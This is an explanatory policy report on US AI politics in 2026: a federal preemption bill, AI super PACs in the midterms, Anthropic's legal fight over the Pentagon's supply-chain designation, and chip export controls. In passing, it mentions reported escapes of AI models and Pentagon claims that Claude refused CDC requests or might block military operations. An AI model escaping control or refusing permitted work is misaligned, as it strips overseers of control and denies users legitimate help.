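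Her change answers Carson's objection about a ceiling, but it gives up much of what companies wanted from the bill. They would have to meet the federal standard and then check whether each state had gone further. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. New York's and California's deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare, but a law that requires an audit would be much harder to compare with one that makes developers liable for damage.

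### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

On the day Trahan released her outline, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal House group that they chair. It will endorse bills and arrange briefings after AI incidents. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides's office, cites the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason for forming the caucus. Obernolte joined, as did Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

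Seven of the other 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven are from Utah, where White House opposition had helped kill Fiefia's bill.

Democrats will need many Republican votes to overcome Trump's opposition to new AI restrictions. In September he argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding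 a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

This arithmetic makes Trahan's choice difficult. A version with floor preemption should pass the new House more easily, but without Obernolte it has less chance of attracting Republican senators or Trump's signature. The July version can more fairly be called bipartisan, but a Democratic majority has little reason to pass it. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Scalise's failure in 2025 shows that this works only if the AI rules don't endanger the larger bill.

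Democrats can investigate without Trump's consent because they will control the committees, which can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Companies can refuse that request today, but after January they may face a subpoena.

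Democrats have not yet agreed on what to pass. Maria Cantwell wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a bill to make developers liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Others propose licences, or federal charters like those of banks. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

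A deadlock would suit the defenders of state laws, which stay in force unless Congress passes an act to preempt them. The elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, so the number of laws will probably grow. That would strengthen the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws and give Congress more of them to override. Trump will keep the Justice Department's task force until January 2029, and a court could rule on one of its challenges before Congress agrees on a bill.

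## The AI super PACs in the 2026 US elections

In July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. A month later, investors and executives who wanted a single national standard launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs meant to elect members of Congress who agreed with them. A rival network, Public First, followed within months to support candidates who wanted stricter rules, and Anthropic became its largest funder. Leading the Future's candidates won far more often in November 2026, but many ran in safe seats.

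### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future's main committee collects donations and passes money to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for issue advertisements and does not have to name its donors. Molly White, who tracks the network's filings in her newsletter Citation Needed, says these layers obscure where the money came from. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that the two affiliates were hiding which firms made their advertisements. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies that were registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

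Very few people funded the network, as Olson's theory of collective action would predict. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to federal filings (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). These gifts total $75 million, almost as much as the network's three committees had reported raising by the summer.

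The strategy came from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent heavily against a few critics of the industry and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements focused on local voters' concerns and did not mention cryptocurrency. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, also handles communications for Fairshake, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors.

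Fairshake's wins frightened politicians who had never been its targets. Doug Calidas of the campaign group ARI told the Los Angeles Times that Democrats and Republicans were "scared they're going to replicate that model". But AI differed from cryptocurrency in two important ways: a rich company in the industry was willing to fund the other side, and the public came to dislike the product.

Supporting both parties also annoyed the White House. Vlasto once worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. According to *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that funding a "Schumer-operative" was "a slap in the face". Trump and Leading the Future both wanted preemption, but Trump also wanted a Republican Congress, and the network was willing to work with either party.

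### Public First and the smaller groups

Brad Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Public First copied its rival's structure, with the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans and a nonprofit called Public First Action. HR NEWS reported that the network supports disclosure rules for frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and opposes preemption of state laws.

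Scripps News found that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections, but Anthropic's gifts may still free other donors' money for campaigning. Like Build American AI, the nonprofit can keep its donors secret, which is awkward for a network that campaigns for transparency.

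Meta stayed out of the congressional contest and planned to spend on state elections instead. It planned to spend $20 million in California through one super PAC and $45 million in other states through another, the American Technology Excellence Project. This was a sensible choice for a company that wanted to avoid AI laws, since most American AI laws come from the states.

Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026, opposes candidates the industry supports. It spent more than $1 million each against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

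### The New York primary of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner would probably win the seat. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. According to Sataua, outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

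The best-known advertisements from both networks were about immigration. Each network told Manhattan Democrats that the other side was helping Trump deport people. Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a donor to Leading the Future. The Jobs and Democracy PAC replied with an advertisement, quoted by NBC News, claiming that "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" were trying to buy the seat.

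Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to HR NEWS.

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's clearest success of the year, because the group had publicly named him as a target. But Lasher also had endorsements from retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. That brought total spending to defeat Bores or elect Lasher to about $18 million, somewhat more than Public First spent supporting Bores.

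Bores thinks the attacks helped him. "Down to the wire, they were sweating," he told Sledge, who writes that many observers thought the spending had boosted Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. The claim is plausible, since few voters can name a state legislator and Bores became nationally known, though a losing candidate has an obvious reason to make it. A single election with a four-point margin can't show whether this gained him more votes than the ICE advertisements lost him.

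Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against it. Leading the Future had defeated a law's author, but Lasher did not oppose that law.

The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Such a threat works only if politicians expect the donors to give again, and after New York some donors reconsidered. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again, according to NDTV Profit. Sam Altman said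 the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Direct spending in primaries | $27 million | About $23 million |
| Direct general-election spending to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

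The first four rows come from NDTV Profit's count in the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Winning both would have raised its win rate to 90%.

These win rates mostly reflect which races each network chose. A donor who supports only incumbents in safe seats can expect to win nearly every time without changing any votes. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's rate matches Fairshake's in 2024, when Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, but Fairshake's wins included three Senate and nine House battlegrounds.

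Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Its largest general-election effort was for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. American Mission also supported Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Think Big supported Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who kept his seat.

Counting candidates also gives a small donation the same weight as a large one. In *Election results*, White examined earlier primaries for 88 seats in which AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side because they lost some of their most expensive races.

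Backing safe seats can still be a reasonable way to seek influence, because the primary often decides who holds them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason, believing that its money would do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. But it often supported favourites in the primaries too. Fox News described two of the Republicans it backed for the Senate, Julia Letlow of Louisiana and Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, as frontrunners, and both had Trump's support. The win rate also excludes the network's most expensive campaign, in New York, because that campaign opposed a candidate.

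Public First's lower win rate is also a poor measure of its influence, because it backed fewer candidates and several of those who lost were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. It did better with Democrats, helping to elect Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. It had also spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a close primary, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

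### Why the spending totals differ

Stan reports that all the AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which is less than the $117 million total for the two networks alone. The $79 million covers only money spent for or against particular federal candidates, so it leaves out office costs, state elections and the nonprofits' issue advertisements.

Leading the Future raised about $75 million through its committees and had just over $20 million left after the election, which is consistent with spending of $54 million. About $27 million of that went directly into primaries and about $10 million into general-election races. The remaining $17 million would have to cover everything else, including more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

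In April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates announced that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The three committees' filings account for only about half of this. Some of the rest may have gone to the nonprofit, whose donors are secret, and some may have been pledges, such as the second gift that Brockman cancelled.

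Public First's total is harder to check. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had added only $1.1 million for the general election by a week before the vote. Together, these amounts are less than half of the $63 million it claims. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, and Public First Action could have spent much of the remainder on issue advertising. The usual figure for the Bores race, $15 million, is also higher than the roughly $13.2 million in a count based on federal filings.

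Totals for a single candidate can differ because reporters count different committees. American Mission alone spent over $2 million on Graham. The $4.8 million figure includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC that promotes data centres and has close links to Leading the Future.

Even the highest of these totals is small compared with the year's largest political spending. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly to help Republicans, and Fairshake spent $166 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Fairshake used $64 million of that against Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had made its reputation, but Brown won this time.

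### Whether AI moved votes

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that over half of voters in the CBS exit poll called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. The Daily Caller News Foundation puts the share of voters who called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" at 56%.

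How important AI appears to voters depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it, since a voter can name any number of major factors but only one top issue. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, taken just before the election, in which 48% chose the cost of living as their top issue, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves at most 13% for AI and everything else combined. Yet in the same poll, 42% said that limiting the construction of data centres was "very important or the most important issue". Many people evidently cared about data centres but voted mainly on something else.

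Democrats had reasons to claim that the issue had helped them. Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Climate Power, a campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll deserves some caution because an advocacy group commissioned it and because voters who have already chosen a party tend to prefer it on most issues.

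Some Republicans reached a similar conclusion. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centres had certainly been a factor, and that the "beat China" argument "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to. Carson thought Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

A national swing against Trump explains more of the results. CBS News called the election a referendum on him, with voters angry about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a data centre in their area too, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

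South Carolina shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by 4.4, a shift of about 22 points. The Bench's *RE* (2026), a memo from a group that supports Democratic candidates, reports similar shifts elsewhere, of 21 points in the Kansas Senate race and 25.5 in Texas. The Bench was advertising its most impressive results, so Andrews did well even for a good Democratic year. Opposition to Graham's ties to the AI industry may have gained Andrews some votes, but a swing of that size can be explained without it.

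The close House races fit the national explanation even better, because the Democrat won in all three districts regardless of which AI network supported the Republican. Flint and Buckhout, both Republicans, lost with Leading the Future's support. Scott Singer, a Florida Republican, had $857,000 in support from Public First's Republican arm and lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

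Local ballot measures give clearer evidence of what people think about data centres, because they carry no party labels. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according to Stan. But a resident who wants to keep a noisy building away from her house may have no view on how the government should test frontier models. The results should worry companies that want to build data centres, but they are much weaker evidence that the public wants the laws Public First supports.

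### Whether money changed candidates' positions

Leading the Future's most embarrassing case was Byron Donalds's successful campaign for governor of Florida. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, but he came to support state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" to make sure AI develops "carefully and transparently". That could mean the national standard the network wants or something much stricter.

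Other beneficiaries agree with their backers, but this does not show that the money persuaded them. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Think Big, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". The network also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, in his primary. Leading the Future said it was "standing behind proven legislative champions" there, so by its own account it chose him for views he already held. On the other side, Foushee promised after her victory to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from developers, but she already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI.

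Many of the advertisements did not mention a particular AI policy, so they could hardly create public pressure for one. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Illinois, Think Big reminded voters that two former members of Congress had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Such advertisements may make politicians grateful to the donors, but they do not give them a mandate from voters to do what the donors want.

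The influence that matters most to the industry may be the hardest to observe. If the memory of what happened to Bores deters a legislator from sponsoring a strict AI bill, a count of election winners won't show it. Donors also need fewer allies in Congress to block a federal law than to pass one. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate.

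However, politicians can now see that the industry's support is unpopular. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending. The 2028 elections will test that prediction, because Leading the Future plans to keep spending and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates that group supports.

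## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to stop both the federal government and Anthropic's other customers from buying the company's products. They acted after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was punishing the company for its public criticism.

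### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

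Military users had looser rules than Anthropic's commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

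In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Over the next three months, Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

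Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

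The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March.

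Agencies including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator moved to drop Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Government lawyers later cited its growing revenue as proof that its reputation had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

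### The arguments over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If the military came to depend on one supplier, that supplier's terms could restrict it much as a law would, but without a vote in Congress.

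Officials also feared that Claude would fail them during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which Michael thought the contract clearly permitted. Government lawyers noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

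Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so the government must trust its developer to some extent. The government's lawyers argued that, even if Anthropic accepted the clause, it might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral views. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). An early critique on the legal site Lawfare called the designation unlawful but agreed that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

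Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. It also thought surveillance law was out of date. For example, an agency may lawfully hold more records than its staff could ever read, and a promise to obey existing law would not stop it from using an AI system to search them all and assemble a profile of each person.

The company also disputed the evidence against it. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation his colleague had questioned. He also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

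That offer weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since a customer who is free to leave can escape the supplier's terms. But the government allowed itself six months to leave, and a supplier's limits could still affect operations during that time. The Pentagon therefore had a sound reason to settle the terms before relying more heavily on Claude, or to choose another company, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do that.

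### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let him exclude a company from certain defence purchases. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of congressional worries in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that these were separate powers and separate designations.

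Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under Section 4713 can petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such route, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives, in a federal district court in California. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

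| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

This arrangement favoured the Pentagon. Anthropic needed to defeat both designations to regain full access to defence work, while the government "only had to win once" (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

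### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In August Lin decided the case without a trial, ruling for Anthropic on nearly every claim. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

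The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and faced no sanctions until it rejected the contract clause. They said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised the company and gave it security clearances. She found no mention in the record of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Hegseth and Trump acted the day after Amodei's statement.

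She also relied on a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the growing risk. Yet on 4 March, after the designation was signed, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

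The government said these continuing negotiations proved that it was not retaliating. Lin thought they suggested that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then make a deal quietly. Either way, Michael's email and Hegseth's earlier threat to declare Claude essential to national defence are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

Lin ruled that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before blacklisting it. Anthropic could then have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a battle. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and any replacement must first pass the Pentagon's tests. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

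The designation also failed under administrative law. Lin read Section 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, and found no explanation of how an open disagreement over contract terms made sabotage likely. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Mondaq reports that the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

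### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The judges in Washington were more cautious. On 8 April they refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, weighing one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

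On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, relied on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how something works. On this reading the developer's motive doesn't matter, and Anthropic could create a risk by training Claude in a way that might limit military operations, even if it could not alter the model afterwards.

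The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted the CDC incident and Anthropic's questions about a military operation as evidence that Claude might fail when lives depended on it. This is fairly weak evidence for an immediate ban, since Anthropic had resolved the CDC problem and did not try to stop the operation. But under this deferential standard, Hegseth did not have to show that a failure was probable.

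The Pentagon had also ignored the 2018 law's requirements to give Anthropic advance notice and a chance to respond. The majority called this a harmless error because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning weakens the protection when an official is determined to act, which is when a company is likely to need it most.

Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law, like Section 3252, requires malicious intent. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The warning is reasonable, because almost any software maker controls how its product works. But the law also requires the government to show that less drastic measures were not reasonably available, and the majority thought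 Hegseth had done so.

Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But party does not fully explain the division, because a Republican president appointed Henderson too.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different laws, so Anthropic can be a supply-chain risk under one and not under the other. The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Contractors need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

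The two courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, but the D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the Section 4713 order and the company's advocacy. One explanation is that Lin judged the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts and the much broader bans they announced, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower order. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for the same reasons.

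Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. In California, the National Law Review reported no further action after Lin's permanent injunction.

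### What rival developers and their staff did

The Pentagon had other suppliers. In summer 2025 it also made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that these companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general standard and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. Such limits would do little to restrict surveillance that the law already allows, which was Anthropic's main worry.

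OpenAI also described technical safeguards that would remain under its control. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published, but he had an interest in disparaging a rival that had just taken his customer. If the safeguards do work, they could block a military request, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading that might make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. The government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the real difference between the companies was that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's clause.

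Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

Anthropic also won support from groups that had opposed it on state laws. The trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which had fought or demanded changes to SB 53, backed the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did CCIA, which campaigns for federal preemption. The three groups' members sell to the government and could face the same treatment, so the groups had reason to defend Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs for the company. Before the May hearing, Thayer's brief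 was the only one listed on the docket in support of the Pentagon.

### Punishment for politics, or for refusing a contract

A government could punish a company for its politics, for arguing in public, or for rejecting a contract. Amodei told staff in his memo that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump and had backed AI regulation, which officials had denounced as an attempt to capture the regulators. The insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts partly support his explanation. But Anthropic kept its Pentagon work for five months after backing SB 53 in September 2025, so its support for regulation was evidently not enough to trigger the ban.

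The evidence is stronger that the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public. Michael's complaint about the press appeared in an official risk assessment, where a reader would expect technical findings. It is also hard to see how removing Claude from the housing finance regulator would protect soldiers. But in April the D.C. Circuit panel had identified the company's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Both accounts may be partly right. The Pentagon may have wanted another supplier because of Anthropic's refusal, and the government may have gone so much further because the company argued in public.

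There is less evidence that the government rewarded OpenAI for its politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future, but the company accepted the clause, which is enough to explain the contract. The administration also kept working with Anthropic when it wanted the company's technology. In April, while the Section 4713 designation was in force, White House officials discussed collaborating with Amodei on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

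The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves unclear how safely other developers can criticise a government customer. At the hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no. His refusal may worry people who fear state control of AI as much as the ban itself does.

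## Chip exports to China

In December 2025, less than three months before he denounced Anthropic, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which can train advanced AI models, to approved Chinese companies. Members of Congress from both parties objected. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include new limits on chip sales in the annual defence bill.

### What the controls restrict

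The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American technology exporters need a licence to sell abroad. Its Entity List names foreign companies, such as the Chinese technology group Huawei, that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods. The bureau also restricts sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds and of the machines that make them. Some of the rules cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

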